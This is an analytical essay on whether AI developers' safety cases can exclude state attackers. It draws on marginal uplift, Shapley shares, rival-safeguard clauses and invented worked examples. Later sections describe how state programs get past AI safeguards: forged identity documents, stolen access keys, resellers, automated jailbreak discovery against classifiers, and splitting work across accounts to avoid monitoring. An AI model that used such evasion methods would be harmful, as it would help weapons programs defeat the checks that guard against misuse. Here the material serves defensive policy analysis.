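Each year the US State Department assesses whether countries keep their arms control commitments. Its 2024 report concludes that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programs. It does not reach that conclusion about China and Iran, but raises concerns about research there that could serve weapons. All four governments deny having such programs, and Russia has made its own accusations about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. The public version of the report includes little of the evidence, so outsiders can't easily judge who is right.

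If the allegations are correct, Russia's program is probably near the advanced end for established weapons, since it inherited Soviet institutes and staff. North Korea's program seems closer to the middle, with a determined government and few contacts with foreign scientists. But it may be short of equipment, which would limit what it could do with good advice. Iran has many well-trained scientists, but sanctions restrict what they can buy, so it may lack materials more than knowledge.

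These placements are guesses, because an allegation that a program exists is almost no evidence of whether it lacks specialists, equipment or competent managers. In the invented example, a program that lacks specialists gains 14 times as much as one that lacks a laboratory.

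## Does the argument hold if every developer uses it?

A weapons program that would gain from one company's model can often gain just as much from a rival's. Each company can then truthfully report that its own model adds little, even if the program gains a great deal from having at least one of them.

In an invented example, three developers, A, B and C, have models that are equally useful to a less advanced state program. The program has a 0.20 chance of success with no model and a 0.35 chance with any one of them, and having all three is no better than having one. If A withdraws its model, the program switches to B's or C's and its chance stays at 0.35. A's marginal uplift is therefore zero, and so are B's and C's. Yet together the three models raise the chance of success by 0.15. With the figures used earlier for such a state (0.1 attempts a year and damage of 3,000 per success), that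 adds 45 in expected harm per year, which no developer's estimate of its marginal uplift includes.

Each developer's arithmetic is correct, but it covers only what would change if that developer alone withdrew, not what would change if all three did.

### Dividing the harm among developers

Game theory has a standard method for dividing a joint result among the parties who produced it, the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. To apply it, imagine that the developers release their models one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each model adds when it arrives. Three developers can release in six orders. Whoever goes first adds 0.15, and the other two add nothing. A goes first in two of the six, so

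A's share = (2/6 × 0.15) + (4/6 × 0) = 0.05

B and C get the same share, and the three shares add up to 0.15. Each developer's share of the harm is 15. If the limit on added harm is 5, as in the earlier example, all three developers pass when they report marginal uplift but fail when they report shares.

The two methods also differ when one model is better than the others. Suppose A's model still raises the program's chance to 0.35, but B's and C's raise it only to 0.30. Marginal uplift counts only A's lead over its rivals, because withdrawing A's model would lower the chance by 0.05 and withdrawing B's or C's would not change it. The Shapley method splits the first 0.10 three ways, since any of the developers could supply it, and assigns the last 0.05 to A. A's share is about 0.083, and B and C have about 0.033 each.

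Adding up marginal uplifts can also overstate the models' combined effect. Suppose a program needs A's model to design a weapon and B's to write the control software, and losing either one would reduce its value from 0.35 to 0.20. Each model then has a marginal uplift of 0.15. Together these come to 0.30, twice the real gain, whereas the Shapley shares of 0.075 each add up to the real gain.

An equal split allocates the harm among developers, but it doesn't predict what would happen if A withdrew. In the original example, A's withdrawal would still change nothing. Shares also get smaller as more developers join. With ten equally useful models, each developer's share is 0.015, or 4.5 in harm, so all ten would be under a limit of 5 even though their combined harm was still 45. If A's safeguards kept the program out completely, A's share would drop to zero and B's and C's would rise to 0.075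 each, leaving the total harm the same.

### A series of small steps

The same harm can go uncounted over time, because a baseline made up of current models rises with every release. If each release may add at most L in harm, n releases can add as much as n × L. With a limit of 5, nine releases can add 45, enough to take the less advanced state from 0.20 to 0.35. Three companies that each released three models a year could add that much in twelve months, even if every assessment were correct and within the limit. A company that added up its own three assessments would count only 15 of the 45.

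A baseline fixed at a past date prevents this because rivals' later releases don't change it, and some current thresholds use one. In a footnote to the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic suggests comparing its model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm at the same scale or cost with older tools, such as those available in 2021.

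But these baselines only help decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need strong safeguards. A rival's release can still affect how strong the safeguards have to be.

### How policies treat rivals' releases

OpenAI considers rivals at two points. When its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards on a model are sufficient, it takes into account the risk that already exists because of other companies' models. The Preparedness Framework also includes a clause about rivals who are less careful. If another developer releases a model that reaches one of the framework's two danger levels, High or Critical, without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that field. It must first rigorously confirm what has happened. It then has to meet three conditions:

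* It judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
* It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
* It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI published it. In the three-developer example, the condition about overall risk barely constrains A. Once C has released an unguarded model that is just as useful to the program, A can remove its own safeguards without raising the program's chance of success. The requirement to stay ahead of the rival is stricter, but A and B only have to be more careful than the least careful company. Suppose A and B each block 90% of the program's requests and C blocks 20%. A and B could both go down to 25%. If a fourth developer then released an equally capable model that blocked nothing, they could go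 down to 5%. The clause does not commit a developer to restoring its safeguards if its rivals improve theirs.

The clause permits OpenAI to relax its safeguards but doesn't require it to. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was strengthening its monitoring and rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still used the framework to classify the company's newest model, but the rewrite could change the clause.

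Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 built the comparison with alternatives into its threshold by reserving the highest risk level for models that would "uniquely" enable someone to carry out a catastrophic threat. On a literal reading, none of the three models in the example does so, because the program could use either of the other two. Meta might still have restricted such a model, because the next level down covered models that gave significant uplift without enabling the whole threat. The framework didn't commit Meta to publishing its assessments, so outsiders had little way to find out how it applied the word "uniquely". Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against the framework.

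Anthropic's approach has changed the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks below acceptable levels. But it allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small. The current policy makes that reasoning central. Anthropic fears that careful developers will pause while careless ones go ahead, which it says has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for.

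Anthropic now reports two kinds of risk, which it defines in its February 2026 risk report. "Marginal" risk is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. "Absolute" risk is the level of risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

The three developers illustrate the difference. Suppose a careful developer's safeguards limit the program's chance of success to 0.22, and a careless developer has no safeguards. The figures are again invented.

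| Situation | A's marginal contribution | "Absolute" contribution, if all developers were like A | What the three models really add |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three careless | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| A careful, B and C careless | 0 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| A careless, B and C careful | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| All three careful | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A's marginal contribution is zero whether it is one of three careless developers or the only careful one. The absolute figure differs between these cases, so a developer can't use its rivals' carelessness to excuse its own. But the name "absolute" is slightly misleading, because the figure doesn't measure the total risk in the world. When A is careful and the others are not, the absolute figure is 0.02, while the program gains 0.15.

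For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic judged the risk "very low but not negligible" on both measures. It gave no numbers, and the assessment covered individuals and small groups, so we can learn little from it about state programs. Reporting both measures is still useful because, as GovAI points out, it lets Anthropic signal that it considers the risk from the industry as a whole too high.

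### The case for marginal reasoning

If withdrawing a model would prevent no harm, the people who would have used it for good purposes lose something and nobody gains. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues apply this reasoning to open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argue that open models spread power over AI more widely, help research and make the technology easier to inspect. A government that restricted these models because of harms people can already cause with a search engine or a closed model would give up those benefits for little in return. They therefore recommend assessing the threat, the existing risk and the existing defenses before asking what open models add. They reviewed studies of several kinds of misuse and found that most had not done enough to establish the added risk.

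Kapoor and colleagues ask what open models add as a class, so a developer should be careful about citing their work to defend a single release. In the three-developer example, their approach would mean comparing 0.35 with 0.20, which gives the whole 0.15. The test misses this harm only if someone applies it to one model at a time.

Anthropic makes a related argument about itself in its risk report. It says that continuing to develop AI passes a cost-benefit test for society because doing so keeps the company in a position to do useful things, such as making safety practices practical enough for others to adopt and informing the world about AI.

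Withdrawal could even increase the harm. Anthropic was able to expose the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 because the hackers used Claude. If they had used a model from a company that doesn't report misuse, governments would have had less warning.

These are serious points, but a developer has to count benefits and harms the same way. If B's and C's models are perfect substitutes for a weapons program, they are probably good substitutes for a hospital or a software company too, so the marginal benefit of A's model is also close to zero. A developer that counts all the benefits of its product but only the marginal harm will nearly always conclude that it should go ahead. Anthropic's argument partly avoids this problem because it rests on things that rivals supposedly wouldn't do. But that is also a claim about substitutes, and it needs evidence just as a claim about states' alternatives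 does.

Developers also usually have options besides selling a model to everyone or withdrawing it. Blocking the accounts of a suspected weapons program barely affects ordinary customers, so even a small chance of preventing harm may justify it.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Arms exporters have long defended sales to brutal governments by saying that the buyer would otherwise go to another supplier. Philosophers have discussed this kind of excuse for decades, and two of their replies address different parts of the problem.

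In a story from Jonathan Glover's paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. At first, each bandit takes one villager's whole bowl. Later the bandits develop scruples, and each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can say that he has harmed nobody, but all the villagers go hungry as before. Glover answers that an imperceptible part of a harm still counts as part of it.

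The bandit story is a good reply to a developer who relies on the moving baseline. A release that raises a program's chance of success by 0.01 may have too small an effect for any feasible test to detect, but enough such releases produce a large gain. The story works less well against a developer with two equal rivals, because the program loses nothing if that developer withdraws, whereas the villagers would have slightly more to eat if one bandit stayed at home.

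Derek Parfit addresses that problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed. Neither shooter made a difference, since the victim would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit's explanation is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. He identifies the responsible group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the example, that group is developers A, B and C. A fourth developer whose model was useless to the program would not belong, because the other three could prevent the harm without it.

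Parfit's argument is a strong reason for A not to report that it contributes nothing. It is less clear that A must withdraw if it knows that B and C will carry on. A shooter gives up nothing worthwhile by not firing, whereas A might deprive patients or researchers of something useful without affecting the program. Unlike the shooters, who mean to kill, the developers don't mean to help a weapons program. The argument gives A a better reason to seek an agreement with B and C than to act alone.

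The excuse may also be factually wrong. If another supplier charges more, delivers later or sells something worse, the first supplier's refusal does reduce the harm. Developers can't know whether this is true without testing the substitutes.

Arms control also offers an example of suppliers limiting a buyer's alternatives. After Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, several governments restricted exports of the ingredients, but their rules differed, so Iraq could look for a country that would still sell to it. In 1985 Australia brought exporting countries together to align their controls, in what became the Australia Group. Its members later adopted a "no undercut" policy. If one of them refuses an export, the others consult it before approving essentially the same sale. One member's refusal can now lead several others to refuse as well.

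### When restraint changes the outcome

A's marginal uplift is exactly zero only if A can be certain that at least one rival will supply the program. Suppose instead that B and C each have a chance q of keeping the program out, independently of each other. If A keeps it out too, the program's chance of success falls on average by

0.15 × q²

because A's restraint matters only when both rivals are also restrained.

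| Chance that each rival keeps the program out (q) | Average fall in the program's chance if A does too | Harm prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.0015 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.0375 | 11.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1215 | 36.45 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 45 |

If each of the two rivals has an even chance of keeping the program out, A's safeguards already prevent more than twice the limit of 5. The harm that one developer's restraint prevents rises steeply as others join in, so the first to act may give up a lot and prevent almost nothing, while the last prevents all of the harm. A's restraint also prevents less when there are more rivals. With nine instead of two, each with a 0.9 chance of keeping the program out, it would prevent about 17 instead of 36.

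A's example may also influence q. If it raised q from 0.5 to 0.6 for each rival, A's restraint would prevent 16.2 instead of 11.25. Developers copy one another to some extent. OpenAI says its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. But copying these practices requires little sacrifice. It is harder to find a case in which one company made a large sacrifice and its rivals followed because of it.

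In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their work. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, although this hurt its competitive position and it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incidents. Neither account shows that one company's restraint caused the other's.

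OpenAI and Anthropic both now want rules that apply to every developer. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* describes OpenAI's proposal that developers show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold of ability, so that careful companies aren't put at a commercial disadvantage. Anthropic has made some commitments that depend on its competitors, and aims to follow its recommendations for the whole industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough, and that different countries' rules should be aligned.

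Promises that depend on what others do can solve the three-developer problem, but only if somebody can check them. If A, B and C each wait to be confident about the other two, and none can see what the others are doing, all three may keep supplying the program. Özcan and colleagues found that outsiders could not verify whether developers had put their safety frameworks into practice. It is also hard to agree on when a threshold has been crossed. OpenAI proposes to base its thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't check the ones OpenAI has published.

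An agreement among A, B and C would also fail if the program could get the same help from a model its own government controls or from published weights. Özcan and colleagues warn that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. Once that happens, q is zero for whatever the published model can do, and it stays at zero because nobody can recall the weights. This applies to each ability separately. Open-weight models already write persuasive emails well, so developers can't do much to stop a state from using AI for that. But Kimi K3 still couldn't write complete browser exploits, so the few companies whose models could write them could make a difference by acting together.

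## When may a safety case leave state attackers out?

Even if rival developers supply the same state programs, a developer has to decide what to say about states in its own safety case. "Excluding" them can mean two things. In a scope exclusion, the developer says that it did not design its safeguards to stop states. In a risk exclusion, it estimates the model's overall risk by counting the harm that states could add as zero. A scope exclusion doesn't justify a risk exclusion, because states could still use the model to cause harm that the safeguards weren't designed to prevent.

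In the earlier invented example, the model added 2 units of harm per year through novices, 10 through an advanced state and 45 through a less advanced one. If safeguards cut the novices' figure to 0.2 but don't affect the states' figures, the developer can honestly report that its safeguards hold the added harm from novices to 0.2 and that it didn't design them for states. If it reports that the model adds 0.2 in total, it leaves out the 55 added through the two states.

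*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic describing its ASL-3 standards as protection against "misuse and model-weight theft by non-state adversaries". This wording leaves state adversaries out of scope, but readers can't infer from it how much a state would gain. Anthropic made a separate claim about that gain to explain why it excluded some states from the security standard.

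A safety case can soundly leave out state attackers even if states would gain a great deal from the model, as long as the developer reports what it leaves out. Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases that requires a developer to explicitly assess and accept the risk from any remaining doubt. They concede that some of these risks may be impossible to quantify. In that case, the developer should report states' contribution to the risk as unknown rather than zero.

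Under Assurance 2.0, a claim also counts as unsupported if reviewers can neither confirm nor refute an objection to it, and so does every claim that depends on it. So a developer that doesn't know whether states gain from its model can't support a conclusion about total risk by excluding state attackers.

### How small the gain has to be

A safety case can soundly leave state attackers out only if the added harm, totalled over every state and every dangerous task, is small compared with the developer's limit. Suppose the limit is 5, and the developer treats the states' total as zero only if it is at most a tenth of that. The largest acceptable gain for the advanced state in the example is then 0.0005, which is far too small for any feasible trial to detect.

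A test that finds no difference also doesn't rule out a gain. If testers run 200 trials with the best alternative and 200 with the new model, and both succeed 35% of the time, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about -0.09 to 0.09. For the less advanced state, a gain of 0.09 would add 27 in harm. A developer can therefore rarely defend a claim of zero, but it has a better chance of defending an upper bound, which it should then include in the total.

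*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing. In a mitigation-based case, it argues that safeguards keep the dangerous ability from people who would misuse it. The argument that states have other options fits neither description, because the model may be capable and its safeguards may fail. But the paper defines a dangerous level of capability "relative to existing tools", so a developer can use the argument in an inability case to claim that the model falls below that level. Whether the model falls below it depends on whose tools the developer uses for the comparison.

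### Six conditions for counting states as zero

The conditions below are a synthesis and not an established standard, though several have precedents in published work.

1. The developer names and dates the baseline. Otherwise "existing tools" could mean a search engine or an open-weight model published last week. OpenAI and Anthropic already date some of their baselines. To check this condition, an outsider should be able to obtain the listed tools and repeat the comparison.
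2. The state has the alternative now. A model that it might steal, or that a rival might publish, reduces its gain only in proportion to the chance of getting it. The developer should look for evidence that the program uses the alternative, or at least that it can download the model and afford to run it.
3. The comparison uses the dangerous task, because two models with similar average scores can differ greatly on the one step that a program can't do. A full rehearsal is usually unethical or too expensive, so Shah and colleagues recommend substitute tasks that closely track the abilities needed for severe harm. Testers should put equal effort into both models. Shah and colleagues cite work that raised scores on a hacking benchmark up to twentyfold with tools and step-by-step reasoning, so unequal effort could hide a real gap or create a false one.
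4. The developer divides states by capability, separately for each kind of harm. If ten states gain nothing and an eleventh gains 0.15, the average gain is only about 0.014. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers name the attackers they are considering and state their assumptions. A reviewer can check whether the list includes programs that have the means to act but lack specialists.
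5. The developer multiplies the gain by the scale of the harm, since a tiny gain for a program that can kill many people may exceed the limit. Shah and colleagues include expected damage in their analysis of threats, and Clymer and colleagues include it in their equations. The developer should publish the number of attempts and the damage it assumed, so that others can try different values.
6. The finding lapses when a model takes a clear lead. The AI Security Institute recommends regular reassessment of safeguards, and the same reasoning applies to states' alternatives. The developer should decide in advance how large a lead on the dangerous task would end the exclusion, and repeat the comparison before each release.

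Information about the state's alternatives is the hardest to get. Barrett and colleagues propose a category of "contextual doubt" for conditions outside a developer's control that greatly affect safety. What a foreign government has on its own computers belongs in that category, and better testing of the developer's model won't reduce the doubt.

### Objections a reviewer should raise

Barrett and colleagues use the term "defeater" for information that casts doubt on part of an argument. Their checklist of possible defeaters is for arguments that a model cannot help with serious hacking, but several items also apply to leaving out state attackers.

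| Item on the checklist | What to look for when a developer excludes states |
|---|---|
| Shifting meanings | "Uplift" that means improvement over the tools of 2023 in one step and over current models in another |
| Circularity | Tests that omit expert users because states supposedly gain little, which the developer then cites as evidence that they gain little |
| Unknown capabilities of attackers | A secret domestic model, which would reduce the gain, or private data and equipment, which might increase it |
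| Unknown types of user | An assumption that every state attacker is an elite agency, when some are contractors or civilian institutes |
| Interaction between safety cases | A security case and a deployment case that each assume the other deals with states |
| Confirmation bias | Comparisons only on tasks where the alternative already does well |

The checklist's example of a shifting meaning is "uplift" having a stricter sense in the main claims than in the claims supporting them. Anthropic's documents show how easily this could happen. Since May 2026, the test in its policy has been whether a model could stand in for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic's safety roadmap, updated on 19 October, still describes the next biological and chemical threshold as significant help to groups such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The roadmap's wording may just be older. But a developer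 would change the meaning of "uplift" partway through its argument if it showed that its model couldn't replace the specialist and concluded that the model didn't significantly help the team.

Barrett and colleagues also estimated how likely eight objections to a hacking safety case, called defeaters, were to be valid. The highest estimate, 73%, was for the objection that attackers' own data would undermine the developer's evaluation. This objection is relevant to states, which may have large private collections of exploits or laboratory results. But the estimates came from 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o mini, so they are more useful for choosing which objections to examine than for judging how likely each one is to be right.

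People who write a safety case for their own product tend to reason toward the conclusion they want. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend appointing reviewers, some from outside the company, to look for flaws. At least one reviewer would need to know what state programs can already do in order to test a claim about them, and most people with that knowledge work for governments.

### Three invented states

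Arden has leading domestic models. Boren has skilled hackers but weak domestic models. Corvia's biological weapons effort has money and laboratories but few specialists. All the numbers are invented. Each state's current options include the open-weight models it can afford to run.

| State and task | Attempts per year × damage | Chance with current options | Chance with the new model | Added harm per year |
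|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden, routine network spying | 500 | 0.600 | 0.601 | 0.5 |
| Arden, attacks that need a new exploit | 500 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 20 |
| Boren, routine network spying | 200 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 10 |
| Corvia, making a biological weapon | 300 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 33 |

A developer could justify leaving Arden's routine spying out of its safety case. It can compare its model with Arden's published models on that task, and if Arden's agencies have better unpublished ones, the developer's model adds even less than the comparison shows. The developer should still check that Arden's hackers use models as good as the published ones, since Chinese state hackers reportedly find Kimi K3 too expensive.

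The exclusion doesn't cover attacks that need a new exploit, because strong domestic models can still fall well short on that task, as Kimi K3 did. The exclusion for routine spying may not last. If the developer's next model raised Arden's chance from 0.60 to 0.63, it would add 15, and the exclusion would have to end.

Boren's hackers can write the exploits that their open-weight model can't, so the new model raises their chance of success only from 50% to 55%. But if it also let the same staff attempt 300 operations instead of 200, the added harm would be 300 × 0.55 − 200 × 0.50 = 65 successful operations instead of 10. A comparison of success rates would miss most of that increase. The developer may have good reason for a scope exclusion admitting that its security wouldn't withstand Boren's best hackers, but it still has to count what they would gain.

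Either exclusion is hardest to justify for Corvia. It gains the most in the table, and its hackers are weak and unlikely to steal the model, so safeguards on the product have a real chance of making a difference. The developer would also struggle to show that Corvia has a good substitute, because published estimates of how far open-weight models lag don't cover biological weapons.

The four rows add up to 63.5. A developer that tested only Arden's routine spying and concluded that "states" gain almost nothing would leave out 63 of that total.

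### What safeguards can do against a state

Including states in a developer's plans can be worthwhile even if no safeguard will stop a determined state, because safeguards can reduce harm without stopping every attempt. If they kept Corvia from getting useful help 40% of the time, they would prevent about 13 in harm per year.

The AI Security Institute distinguishes between safeguards that stop attackers from accessing a model and safeguards that stop them from getting harmful help once they have access. Identity checks and regional bans are of the first kind. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that since 12 November Anthropic has barred people and businesses in unsupported regions, including China, and overseas companies controlled from those regions.

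Enforcement has been uneven. The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации*, a Russian news article, reports that Anthropic asks some users for a passport and a photo of themselves, either after suspicious activity or in spot checks. A Russian living in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude, said he lost his account immediately after showing his Russian passport. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes similar complaints on several websites. According to EconoTimes, some people who verified with Chinese passports lost their accounts while others kept theirs.

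These reports come from the users themselves, and Anthropic's reasons for closing their accounts are unclear. They suggest that the checks can exclude people who present their own documents, including some with a legitimate claim to use the service. An intelligence service, however, can use somebody else's documents. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026), people in the biological cases got around regional controls. Attackers can also avoid the checks by using a verified customer's access. Anthropic's September misuse report describes criminals who used one stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

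Clymer and colleagues suggest a way to measure how much account bans slow attackers. In the main test, the developer lets red-team testers keep their accounts but adds time to a tester's score whenever it would have banned the account. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers can't use. For a state program, that adjustment is the most important step, because such programs routinely use forged documents and stolen keys.

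The delay from account bans could vary greatly between states. Suppose a program needs answers to 300 requests and the developer bans each account after 50, so the program needs six accounts. If it has to recruit a helper abroad for each account, and each recruitment takes ten days, getting all six takes 60 days, compared with six hours if an intelligence service can supply one per hour. Resellers narrow this difference by selling access to anyone who can pay, so developers have to detect resellers as well as individual users.

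Classifiers, which work after a user has gained access, are also vulnerable to a well-equipped team. According to Anthropic's roadmap, its automated system for finding jailbreaks beat the best human bounty entry on 23 of 24 combinations of question and biological classifier and tied on the other. The system took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic can use the system to fix its classifiers before release, but a state with a similar system might also find new jailbreaks quickly. The state would have to avoid bans while it searched.

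A state is also likely to keep a good jailbreak secret. Clymer and colleagues propose that developers fix a dangerous weakness within a month of identifying it. In one simulation with illustrative numbers, that was fast enough, because harm took three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared. But the developer has to learn of the jailbreak first, and the red team they propose looks for jailbreaks on social media and black markets, where a state would have little reason to share one.

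Monitoring can catch a user whom the other safeguards missed. Shah and colleagues list a user's earlier conversations and those of other users among the information a developer can use. Comparing users matters against state attackers because a team can split a suspicious project among several accounts that each look harmless. But stricter monitoring costs more, slows the service and flags more innocent users. Anthropic aims to have a system by January 2027 that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with hacking on some of its products.

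Monitoring also produces intelligence. KEYT quotes Anthropic's view that AI providers will have a view of threats in real-world use that "even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack." The risk of exposure may deter an agency that could run a slightly weaker model privately, but a program with no good private alternative has to accept that risk or do without the monitored model.

Staged release, in which a developer gives a new model to selected users first, has the most encouraging record so far, since none of the hacking in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos. Limits on access to Mythos and extra safeguards on Fable may have helped, but these models had been available for less time than the older ones, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

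CITP, Princeton University's technology policy center, argued in 2024 that tools for detecting AI-written text would still catch attackers with fewer resources, even though sophisticated attackers could avoid detection by using open-weight models. The same is probably true of most safeguards against states. A program with its own strong models, forged documents and a team of jailbreakers loses little, while one that depends on a foreign company's product may lose months or give up.

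Blocked programs can also switch to another developer's model, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that safeguards vary greatly between companies. Blocking Corvia would lower its chance of success from 0.35 to 0.24 only if it couldn't find an equally good model with weaker safeguards.
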